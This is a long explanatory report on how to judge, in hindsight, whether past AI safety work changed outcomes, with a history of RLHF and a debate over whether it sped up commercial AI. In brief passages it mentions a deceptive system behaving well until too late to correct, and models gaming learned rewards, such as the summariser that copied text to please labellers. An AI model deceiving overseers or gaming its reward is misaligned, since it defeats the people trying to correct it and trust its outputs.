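# Which past AI safety work changed outcomes: assessments in hindsight

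## What it means for past safety work to have changed an outcome

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing severe harm. It includes technical research on how to train, test and understand AI systems, and work on the company policies and laws that govern them. A few people began working on it around 2000, when no AI system could have done much damage. By 2026 the largest AI companies and several governments had adopted methods and proposals that those people had worked on for years. That does not prove that the early work mattered, since a company might have developed the same method a year later without it.

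Judging a piece of past work therefore means comparing what happened with what would have happened if its authors had not done it, with everything before it the same. Nobody observed that alternative, which is called the counterfactual. Most disagreements about the record of AI safety are about counterfactuals, though people often argue as if they were about facts.

### The safety community and its critics

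Much of the early work came from researchers, organisations and funders who worked on severe risks from AI before this was common. Members of this network call it the safety community. Many had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, or to the rationalist movement, which grew up around online writing on reasoning and AI.

- **2000:** Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
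- **2014:** The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines more capable than people.
- **2015:** AI risk dominates a large effective altruism conference, with Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk on the main panel. OpenAI starts up at the end of the year.
- **2021:** Former OpenAI staff start Anthropic. Buck Shlegeris and others start Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory for technical safety work.
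- **2023:** Anthropic publishes a safety framework, a policy that ties levels of AI capability to safeguards, and the British government sets up an AI Safety Institute.
- **2026:** Anthropic issues a new "constitution" for its Claude models. Its lead author, Amanda Askell, had attended the 2015 conference as a doctoral student in philosophy.

That year, effective altruists argued online about the network's record. A former journalist started the argument by taking back a warning he had published after the 2015 conference. He had gone there thinking of effective altruists as the people who paid for malaria nets and campaigned for cage-free hens, but found that most conversations were about AI. His article warned that speculation about a technology that did not exist was leading the movement astray. Eleven years later, he wrote that he had been obviously wrong, and that the people he met there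 had made a heavy personal bet on AI and won.

A sceptic replied that there was no clear evidence that the safety community had changed the course of AI for the better. The sceptic argued that *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999) had already made dangerous machines a familiar idea, so recent progress in AI might have alarmed popes and diplomats on its own. An outsider could not name a breakthrough from MIRI in 25 years or from Redwood in five. Companies already had a reason to study what goes on inside their models, since customers do not want a black box. On this view, things would have gone much the same way without the safety community. Another reader, who had once expected AI to come to nothing, answered that the community had been right about how AI would progress, and that whether it had changed the risk was a separate question.

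A defender answered the sceptic's challenge by listing better-staffed government institutes, independent groups that test models, training programmes for new researchers, and policy advocacy. Another participant objected that these were all intermediate steps, and that the sceptic doubted both that they led to safer AI and that they depended on the community. The defender conceded part of this but replied that AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. If that is right, some of what the sceptic asked for could not yet exist.

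### From work to result

The two sides were talking about different steps in the same process. First, someone does a piece of work. Then a company or government adopts it (uptake). The adoption changes a decision about what to train, release, restrict, fund or make law, and this report counts that change as an outcome. Finally, the decision makes the world safer or less safe than it would otherwise have been.

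Suppose a research group writes a test of whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a company runs it before each release and publishes the scores. The company has adopted the test, but if it would have released every model on the same day with the same safeguards whatever the scores, the test has changed no decision. Now suppose a bad score leads the company to hold a model back for two months. The test has changed a decision, but if a rival releases an equally capable model in the same week, the danger to the public may be about what it would have been without the delay. Citations, adoptions and mentions in official documents are therefore weak evidence that safety work changed a decision, and a changed decision is weak evidence that the work reduced the danger.

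A result can also be overdetermined, meaning that several independent causes would each have produced it at about the same time. If two groups each persuade a minister, and either would have been enough, the outcome changes only if both are removed. A strict counterfactual test therefore gives neither group credit, which sounds odd when the two are considered together but is correct for a funder deciding whether to support one of them.

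Safety work that made a difference can have done so in several ways. Australia's plan for an AI Safety Institute, which came up in the 2026 argument, is an example. Advocates worried about severe risks had lobbied for such a body. They might have secured an institute that Australia would otherwise never have had, brought it forward by a couple of years, or led a body that was coming anyway to take on severe risks along with more familiar harms. The sceptic noticed that the government's statements dwelt on deepfake pornography and jobs, and took this as a sign that the decision would have come regardless. Those statements are mainly evidence about whether advocates shaped the institute's purpose, because if they had, we would expect their concerns to show in how ministers described it. They are much weaker evidence against advocates having got it set up sooner, since ministers may justify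 a decision to voters on grounds other than the ones that first led them to consider it.

Showing that safety work changed an outcome doesn't show that the change was good. The size of an effect and whether it was good or bad need separate evidence, and critics of AI safety often confuse the two. The charge that the field sped up dangerous AI implies that it had a large influence, whereas the sceptic said it had hardly any, and both can't be right about the same piece of work. Whether an effect was good also depends on which results an assessor counts. One participant pointed out that Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, about $37.8 billion at the valuations of the time, and that some of this would probably go to global health. Those donations would be a consequence of the early interest in AI risk, but they wouldn't show whether AI had become safer.

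### Counting years gained

For work that brought something forward, there is a simple way to put a number on the gain. List the ways things might have gone without the work, give each a probability, and multiply each probability by the delay:

expected years gained = p₁ × t₁ + p₂ × t₂ + … + pₙ × tₙ

Here p is the probability of a branch, t is how many years later the practice would have arrived in that branch, and the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose companies adopted a safety practice after a particular paper, and an assessor thinks that without the paper they would most likely have adopted it a year later, might have adopted it three years later, and had a small chance of not adopting it within a decade.

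| Without the paper, the practice arrives | Probability | Years gained | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| one year later | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
| three years later | 30% | 3 | 0.9 |
| not within ten years | 10% | 10 | 1.0 |
| **Expected gain** | | | **2.5** |

The expected gain is 2.5 years, although the most likely delay is one year. The least likely branch, a ten-year delay, contributes 1.0 of the 2.5 years, or 40%, and has the thinnest evidence. The figure of ten years is also a choice about where to stop counting. An assessor who counted up to twenty years would get an expected gain of 3.5 years, with 57% of it from that branch. If the chance of a long delay rises from 10% to 20%, and the chance of a one-year delay falls to match, the expected gain rises to 3.4 years. If the chance of a long delay is only 2%, and the one-year branch gets the difference, the gain falls to about 1.8 years.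 Studying a single case seems unlikely to show whether the chance is 2% or 20%. Two careful assessors can therefore agree on every documented fact, agree that someone else would probably have done the work within a year, and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of nearly two.

The figure of 2.5 years also measures only how much sooner companies had the practice. If there is only a one-in-five chance that the practice altered any decisions once companies had it, the expected gain in altered decisions is half a year. To estimate the benefit, the assessor then has to say what each earlier year was worth, which can be a negative number. That value can also vary, since a year's head start on a safeguard is worth little when models are weak and perhaps a great deal when they are dangerous. The formula doesn't work for research that changed the form of something, because there is no later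 date at which the same thing would have arrived without it.

### Kinds of evidence

The oldest source of evidence about what would have happened otherwise is independent discovery. If two groups did the same thing at about the same time without knowing of each other, it is hard to argue that either was necessary. The American sociologist Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that the history of science holds thousands of such cases, which he called multiples. Two other sociologists, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, had published a list of some 150 in 1922. Merton took multiples to suggest that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to a problem. He noted that this idea was itself a multiple, since Macaulay, Comte, Engels and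 Einstein had all come upon it, and that Francis Bacon had set down some of its ingredients 350 years earlier.

In a 1961 paper Merton had gone further and proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", so the ones made only once need special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on a University of Turku blog, gives the example of Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English natural philosopher. Many of his discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again. This is about as close as history comes to an experiment on the counterfactual, because nobody had used those results before they were rediscovered.

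Merton's argument that discoveries are inevitable is weaker for AI safety than it looks. It counts a second discovery as a multiple whether it came fifteen days or fifteen years after the first, but AI moves so fast that the length of the delay is most of what an assessor wants to know. The claim that someone else would "in principle" have made a discovery is also very hard to refute, because when there is only one discoverer, a defender can always say that the others gave up when they heard the news. Merton also held that discoveries are inevitable only if enough investigators are attending to the problem. The main claim for the safety community is that it turned attention to certain problems when few others cared about them. If so, discoveries about those problems would have become inevitable only after the community had done its work. His evidence also concerns discoveries, so it is little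 guide to later steps in the chain, such as a government's decision to pass a law, which a second government does not discover independently.

A second approach compares teams that had ties to the safety community with teams that had none. If unconnected companies did the same work at the same time, the community probably was not needed. In the 2026 argument, someone tried a rough version of this to answer the claim that companies would study their models' inner workings for commercial reasons alone, comparing citation counts for recent papers in that field with an outside rating of how seriously each company took safety. Anthropic and Google DeepMind came well ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI far ahead of everyone else. If customers' dislike of black boxes were the main cause, the work should be spread more evenly, because all these companies have customers. The comparison is suggestive, but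 it covered only a handful of companies and relied on a crude search that handled Anthropic's papers badly. The companies also differ in much besides their ties to safety researchers, including how much research of any kind they publish. A deeper problem is that few teams are truly unconnected. People change jobs and everyone reads the same papers, so a company with no ties to the community may still be copying one that has them.

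Tracing works backwards from a result, through documents and people, to the work that contributed to it. The most thorough attempt was a study of military research, not AI. In the 1960s the Pentagon wanted to know what it was getting for its research spending, which led to *Project Hindsight* (1969) by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering. Teams of military and civilian specialists analyzed 20 weapon systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a cargo aircraft, a torpedo and a night-vision scope. They looked for science and technology that earlier equipment for the same job had lacked, then traced each new element back to an "Event", which they defined as a novel idea together with the activity in which someone examined or tested it. They documented 710 Events, naming people, places, dates and funders.

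Its staff had good reason to start from the weapon and work backwards, because pilot studies had shown that scientists, especially those doing more basic work, seldom knew many of the eventual uses of their findings. The staff also acknowledged the method's drawbacks. What a team found depended heavily on how much its members already knew, so even a brilliant young scientist made a poor tracer. Each team had about three months per system, and hundreds of respondents had to search old files and their own memories. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering estimated that the 710 Events were between a third and a half of what a more exhaustive search might have found. And since every trace began from equipment that worked, the study included almost no research that led nowhere.

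The larger weakness is that a trace can establish that a law's drafters read a certain paper without showing what they would have written otherwise. Sometimes a good trace does help show whether the work was replaceable. Project Hindsight looked at a sample of important scientific contributions from people whom their contemporaries did not consider leading experts. Their peers commonly knew what they were trying and disagreed sharply about its merit, and in each case the person who succeeded had broken away from the group and found new funding. That is very different from Merton's picture, in which someone else would have made the same discovery. For AI safety, showing that capable people knew of an approach and rejected it would be better evidence that the work was hard to replace than any number of citations.

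People who took part in a decision know things that no document records, such as which argument changed a director's mind, and their testimony is often the only source for decisions inside companies. But like everyone else, they did not observe the counterfactual. They also have reasons to exaggerate their part, and people scoring their own past bets are prone to several well-known biases. They may have reasons to keep quiet, too. The defender in the 2026 argument remarked that effective altruism has a bad name in many places, so some of its successes do better if nobody credits the movement with them, and that many cases are hard to discuss in public. If that is true, the public record leaves out some real influence, while also containing claims that nobody can check. The Hindsight staff also found that researchers are often badly placed to know who used their ideas. An adopter who says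 "we had planned this already" or "we would never have thought of it" is usually a more useful witness, though adopters also have reputations to protect.

### How the choice of period can decide the answer

Every assessment has to stop looking somewhere. Two American studies of the 1960s show how much can turn on where.

Sherwin and Isenson, who had led Project Hindsight, summarised its findings in *Science* in 1967. They classed 91% of the Events as technology and 9% as science. Undirected science, meaning science done without a practical aim, accounted for 0.3%, or about two of the 710 Events. Taken at face value, this suggests that a government wanting better weapons should spend almost nothing on undirected science.

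The National Science Foundation, which funds pure research, responded by commissioning a study from the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced the origins of five innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a chemistry technique). *TRACES* classified about 70% of the key events as research with no particular application in view, and the rest as either research aimed at an application or development.

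Hindsight counted only contributions made after 1945, so it looked back roughly twenty years. TRACES went back as far as the 1850s. Its trace of ferrites begins with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends with the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s, so a twenty-year limit would have cut off everything before the early 1930s. Hindsight's own data suggest that such a limit can hide slower contributions. Basic research on an assigned problem was used in weapons about nine years after its conception, but some undirected research took twenty years or more, the full length of the study's window. Sherwin and Isenson acknowledged that their results did not call into question the value of undirected science over fifty years or longer.

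The TRACES figures allow a rough check on how much of the disagreement comes from the window. By twenty years before an innovation, 70% of the research with no application in view had already taken place, against 38% of the research aimed at an application. If 70 of 100 events had no application in view, a twenty-year limit would leave 21 of them. It would also leave about 19 of the other 30, if those all followed the pattern of aimed research. The share of pure research would fall from 70% to a little over half, and it would fall further if development work, which tends to come last, were counted separately. The window can therefore explain the loss of a clear majority, but not a share as low as 0.3%.

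The rest of the gap has other causes. Hindsight examined improvements to established military equipment and left out the science that old and new weapons had in common. TRACES examined new kinds of civilian inventions and stopped at their first introduction. Each TRACES team classified events for itself, with less detailed rules than Hindsight had. Hindsight's totals also gave every Event the same weight, so the transistor, one of its few Events from basic science, counted no more than any other. There is also some evidence that Hindsight's shorter window did not cut off the period with the most relevant work. Counting back in time, the number of Events in most of the weapon systems was already falling well before the twenty-year limit.

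Both sponsors had a stake in the results, and both got conclusions that suited their budgets without having to invent any data. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, calls the National Science Foundation's studies "very unscientific" and sees them as an attempt to discredit Hindsight in advance. But the Hindsight preface goes straight from the finding that defence money had supported 95% of the useful knowledge to the conclusion that the Pentagon would keep asking for research funds.

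The sceptic who complained that Redwood had produced no visible breakthrough in five years was allowing less time than the nine years that directed basic research took to reach a weapon. The complaint could still be fair, because ideas may well travel faster in software than in missiles. A longer window would help Redwood's defenders by giving its work more time to be used, but it would also give everyone else more time in which they might have done the same work themselves.

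## How training on human feedback was developed and adopted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the system learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, some of them worried about severe risks from AI, made the method work with modern neural networks in 2017. Five years later, OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. Few pieces of safety work have been so clearly adopted, so most of the doubt is about whether and when companies would have developed the method anyway.

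### How the method works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in text from the internet, which makes it good at continuing a document but unreliable at doing what a user asks. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward, could in principle correct this, but nobody can write a formula that scores how helpful an answer is. People can usually tell which of two answers is better, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on their choices.

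OpenAI's version begins with supervised fine-tuning, which means further training on good answers that people have written. People then compare answers from the resulting model, and the comparisons train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). To connect the numbers with the choices, researchers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

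P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A one-point lead means that people should prefer A about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead means 88%. Chess ratings work in much the same way. Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss, averaged over all comparisons, as small as possible:

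loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the answer the person chose and y_l the one they rejected. If the reward model put the chosen answer one point ahead, the loss is 0.31, and if it put the rejected answer one point ahead, the loss is 1.31.

In the last step, reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward includes a penalty for drifting away from the model as it was before this step:

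R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to answer y, π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before, and β sets how much drift costs. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become twenty times as likely loses 0.3 points. The penalty is there because the reward model has only learned from answers that resemble the original model's. Far from those, it may give high scores to nonsense, and the language model would learn to write nonsense.

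### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, who led much of this work at OpenAI, recalled his reasons for it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train it on those judgements, an idea he first wrote about in 2015. He expected simple versions to have problems, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a deceptive system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. He was interested in remedies such as iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to help them judge work they could not judge alone. These also relied on learning from scarce, expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to, along with many people working on alignment, thought this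 was impractical. He took up RLHF partly to show that this could be done, so that others would start on the harder problems.

When Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered using simulated feedback for the first experiment. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real people would be more convincing. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which they preferred. With 700 comparisons, a system trained on their answers nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight robotics tasks, although it never saw the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the system matched or beat ordinary training on some games but never got past the first level of Q*bert. Nobody had a reward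 function for making a one-legged robot do backflips, but the system learned to do it from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

The researchers addressed the objection about cost by estimating that an Atari run needed about $36 of human labour at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 of computing. They also found that people had to keep giving feedback as the system changed. When they collected comparisons only at the start, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally indefinitely.

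The method was harder to apply to language. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, another OpenAI researcher, helped Christiano build a prototype with LSTMs, an older kind of neural network for text, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018, a schedule he later called about 2.5 times too optimistic. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around the time of the prototype, was more convinced that language was the right thing to work on. He wanted to start with RLHF and then move on to debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and in 2018 he started a larger team.

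That team's first results came from GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, needed only 5,000 comparisons to make the model's stories more cheerful or more descriptive, and labellers preferred these to stories from the untuned model 86% of the time. Summarising went less well, because the model learned to copy, which the labellers rewarded but the researchers did not want. After 60,000 comparisons it had become what the researchers called a "smart copier", taking whole sentences from Reddit posts 71% of the time and from news articles 98% of the time. Labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, probably because copied sentences are quick to check for accuracy.

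Irving left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team. The next study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), was largely an effort to fix the labelling. The researchers collected comparisons in batches, trained the labellers and answered their questions in a chat room. Eventually labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). With 64,832 comparisons, a model of 1.3 billion parameters wrote summaries that people preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger with supervised training alone. Longer summaries accounted for only about five percentage points of the advantage.

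Christiano thought the method now looked ready for production, and some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products under Ryan Lowe. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike, a DeepMind co-author of the 2017 paper, took over his team. The product work became InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors. They used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. For each reward-model prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

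Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. This well-known result is weak evidence about RLHF in particular, because InstructGPT had also had supervised fine-tuning. Labellers also preferred the largest InstructGPT to a model of the same size with supervised fine-tuning alone about 73% of the time, which is a better measure of what RLHF added. That figure may slightly understate the contribution of human comparisons, because the researchers had used the reward model to pick the best version of the supervised model.

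OpenAI released ChatGPT, a conversational model trained with RLHF, in November 2022. People still dispute how much of its commercial success came from RLHF.

### Earlier and parallel work

Researchers were already training systems on human feedback before 2017. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone presented TAMER, which learned a model of reward from a human trainer, in settings simple enough for it to pick up the desired behaviour quickly. Riad Akrour and colleagues published work on learning from preferences in 2011 and 2012, as did Aaron Wilson and colleagues in 2012. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour's and that they asked for feedback much as Wilson had. But Akrour's continuous tasks had only four degrees of freedom, his reward depended on hand-coded features, and Wilson's experiments used simulated human answers.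 Christiano and colleagues claimed to have scaled the approach up, and they placed their work in a wider trend of scaling up ways to learn rewards, to which several other groups were contributing. A 2019 survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, likewise treats their work as an extension of older methods to deep learning. Without them, someone else would very likely have tried preferences with deep learning within a couple of years.

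*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) is the closest thing to an independent discovery of the method for language. It came from the Technical University of Darmstadt and Bar-Ilan University in the same month as the paper by Ziegler's team, and it addressed a problem in summarisation research. Researchers were training summarisers to score well on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, but people rated fewer than half of the summaries with good ROUGE scores as good. Böhm's team fitted a reward model to 2,500 human-rated summaries, found that the Bradley-Terry loss worked better than predicting the ratings directly, and used the reward model to train a summariser with reinforcement learning. In a small test on 20 articles, people rated the new system's summary higher for 75% of the articles and the ROUGE-trained system's summary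 higher for 15%.

The paper does not cite the 2017 work. The team may still have known of it, but their own field had given them enough reason to do the research. They also suggested trying the idea on translation and dialogue. Their system was still very different from InstructGPT, because reinforcement learning only chose which sentences to extract, and a separate model did any rewriting.

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology let people chat with more than 40 dialogue models over several months. They then trained new models on signs that people were enjoying themselves, such as positive sentiment and longer conversations, and penalised drift from a pre-trained model. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used the same kind of penalty and credited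 Jaques's work of 2017 and 2019, so one main component of OpenAI's RLHF for language came from outside the company.

Jaques and her colleagues cited the 2017 paper as an example of having people press a button to show their preferences, which they said "does not scale". So a capable team rejected the central assumption of RLHF two years after the first demonstration. This supports Christiano's memory of widespread doubt, which might otherwise look self-serving. As with the rejected approaches in Project Hindsight, it also suggests that the work was hard to replace.

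Even so, the dates suggest that the speed of this work depended largely on progress in language models. Christiano's prototype failed in 2017, and in 2019 three groups published within about three months of one another. Böhm's best reward model was built on BERT, Google's pre-trained language model, and did much better than versions without it. The two-year lead on robots and Atari games probably brought forward the method's use on language by much less than two years.

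Google used crowdworkers' labels to fine-tune its dialogue model *LaMDA* (2022) and to train discriminators, which are classifiers that score the model's responses. According to a participant in the discussion under Christiano's post, Google trained LaMDA without RLHF. It could have gone on to train the model by reinforcement learning against the discriminators, a short step that OpenAI's papers had described in detail. But LaMDA's developers were encouraged by how much they had gained from modest amounts of fine-tuning data, which may be why they were in no hurry.

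### Whether the early adopters were independent

If RLHF was bound to happen, we would expect companies with no link to OpenAI's team to have adopted it early. DeepMind and Anthropic don't count, because both had links to that team. Three of the 2017 paper's six authors worked at DeepMind, and Irving brought his experience of the language work when he moved there. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Amodei, its chief executive, co-wrote the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers, and Amanda Askell, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, had already moved to Anthropic when that paper came out.

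In the discussion under Christiano's post, a critic argued that no other laboratory focused on capabilities, apart from Anthropic, had set up RLHF by the time of ChatGPT. Christiano replied that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success, would have done RLHF or something equally good. The critic answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away if Christiano had warned him that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI.

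Schulman is a better example than the critic allowed. He was the lead author of PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that OpenAI used in its language work, and he would still have been there without Christiano's project. But he worked alongside a working RLHF team, so his case shows that OpenAI might have recovered quickly from losing the project and is little evidence about anyone else. The lack of an outside adopter is evidence that RLHF was not inevitable, but it is weaker than it looks because GPT-3 only appeared in mid-2020, few companies had anything comparable, and there was not much money in making such models pleasant to talk to until ChatGPT.

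### What later methods have replaced

Since 2022 researchers have found substitutes for each part of the method. One is AI feedback, in which a model compares the responses instead of a person. With the prompt printed in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), a model reads a conversation and two possible responses, then chooses the response that better meets a stated principle, regardless of their other merits. People still choose the principles, and the judging model may have learned from human comparisons.

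Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps the comparisons and drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. With the drift penalty in place, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β), a result that Ziegler and colleagues had already used to check how far their training fell short. Turned around, this makes the reward equal to β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, so the Bradley-Terry loss becomes:

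loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π₀(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π₀(y_l|x)])

Ordinary training can minimise this directly. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists several related methods, including one that needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each output instead of a comparison between outputs.

Rewards based on checkable answers differ most from RLHF, because nobody needs to state a preference when a program can confirm that a sum is right or that code passes its tests. Such rewards have become central to training models that reason through problems, but they work only where an answer can be checked. Among the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sorted, about 57% were open-ended writing and brainstorming, and about 18% were classification and question answering. For its R1 model of January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used checkable rewards for mathematics and code, and a reward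 model of human preferences for general requests.

Frontier developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to know what share of it relied on human comparisons in 2025 and 2026. The share is probably much smaller than in InstructGPT. Preferences learned from people or models still seem to matter for helpfulness, tone and refusals, which no program can grade.

### How much later RLHF would have come

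Christiano thinks RLHF "would have got done later when it mattered". He has an incentive to think so, because some people in the safety community blame RLHF for speeding up AI, and the more inevitable it was, the less blame he deserves. One of these critics pointed out that if others would have done it anyway, its benefits should be discounted too. Christiano replied that doing things sooner is the main effect of most work in science and engineering.

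How much sooner depends on what counts as RLHF. As a technique for games and simulated robots, it might otherwise have come a year or two later. Research on summaries would hardly have been delayed, given the Darmstadt paper. The version that affected decisions about products was RLHF on a large, general-purpose language model. A delay of only six months is possible there, because every component was public or nearly so by the end of 2019, and from 2020 GPT-3's customers gave OpenAI a reason to want a model that followed instructions. Three years seems possible too, because Google did not use RLHF for LaMDA even with OpenAI's papers to read, and a team starting fresh would have had to discover for itself that careless labelling produces models that just copy text. A much longer delay is hard to believe, because any successful chatbot would have led rival companies to look for ways to improve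 on it.

The probabilities in this table are a judgement from that evidence, and the method is the one already used for years gained.

| Without OpenAI's work of 2017–2020, RLHF reaches a product | Probability | Years gained | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| six months later | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| eighteen months later | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| three years later | 20% | 3 | 0.60 |
| **Expected gain** | | | **1.5** |

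On these figures, something like InstructGPT would have arrived in the second half of 2023 instead of early 2022. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the shortest delay to the longest raises the expected gain to 1.75 years.

If RLHF had arrived later, developers would have used other methods in the meantime. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 (2022) by supervised fine-tuning on outputs that reviewers had rated highly, without reinforcement learning against a reward model. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a model that revised its answers in response to written comments and was then fine-tuned on the best revisions. Christiano thought that if nobody had developed RLHF, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods like these worked just as well. He also noted that models might eventually predict human preferences well enough that developers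 would not need to collect new ones, so a late start could have led straight to AI feedback. The early work therefore seems to have given developers the benefits of RLHF over supervised fine-tuning a year or two sooner.

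## Whether training on human feedback sped up commercial AI

Getting RLHF into products sooner may also have done harm. A model that follows instructions is easier to sell, and sales attract investment that pays for more powerful models. People who feared those models may therefore have helped to speed up their development. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that this effect was small. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that it was large, and the two then gave numerical estimates.

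### The argument over ChatGPT

Habryka thought ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He credited RLHF with most of the effect because he thought it was almost the only real difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The biggest problem with earlier chatbots had been that they said controversial things, and he thought RLHF gave developers much finer control over this than collecting example dialogues for a model to imitate.

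Christiano replied that OpenAI would have got a very similar reaction with supervised training on good dialogues. The model behind ChatGPT was considerably more capable than GPT-3, and most people had not noticed the progress in between. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users and let anyone try it, whereas it had built its earlier models for software developers. He argued that the public was going to find out how good language models had become sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so on this view ChatGPT brought that discovery forward by about three and a half months.

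Habryka was wrong about how little separated ChatGPT from GPT-3, but his argument from past predictions was better. He recalled people telling him before ChatGPT that RLHF could not matter much commercially, because if it did, companies would already have been working on it. He thought Christiano was one of them but said he might be misremembering. Analysts at UBS then estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, faster than any earlier consumer application, and Habryka raised his estimate of its effect by half. Companies had clearly overlooked something valuable, but it may have been the free chat window rather than RLHF, since they had neglected both equally.

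### Why effects can add up to more than the total

Christiano also objected that Habryka's figure left no room for other causes. GPT-3, Microsoft's willingness to invest, Google's early caution about large models and the existence of OpenAI had all affected spending on AI. If each were given credit on the same scale as ChatGPT, the total would far exceed the amount by which investment could have varied.

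Habryka replied with a rough estimate. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, that it could vary by about half from year to year, and that successful products accounted for half of that variation. Products would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and $10 billion is 8% to 20% of that amount.

Christiano then found a flaw in his own objection. When causes are independent, their effects do not have to add up to the total variation, but their variances do. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation, a measure of the typical swing:

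Var(total) = Var₁ + Var₂ + … + Varₙ

Suppose 100 independent causes each push investment up or down by $10 billion. Each has a variance of 100, and together they have a variance of 10,000, so each accounts for 1% of the total variance. The standard deviation of the total is $100 billion, much less than the $1,000 billion the effects would add up to if they all pushed the same way, because they largely cancel. If Habryka's range of $50 billion to $125 billion is a standard deviation, ChatGPT has to account for between 0.6% and 4% of the variance due to products, a much more modest claim than 8% to 20%.

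The correction removes an objection to the $10 billion figure but adds no evidence for it. The causes were also not independent, since ChatGPT could not have existed without OpenAI or the underlying model. Another participant noted that counterfactual effects can then exceed the total for a different reason. If a company worth $10 billion needed both of its founders, removing either one would lose the whole $10 billion, so their counterfactual effects add up to $20 billion. When any one of several causes would have been enough to produce the result, the effects add up to less than the total.

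### From dollars to weeks

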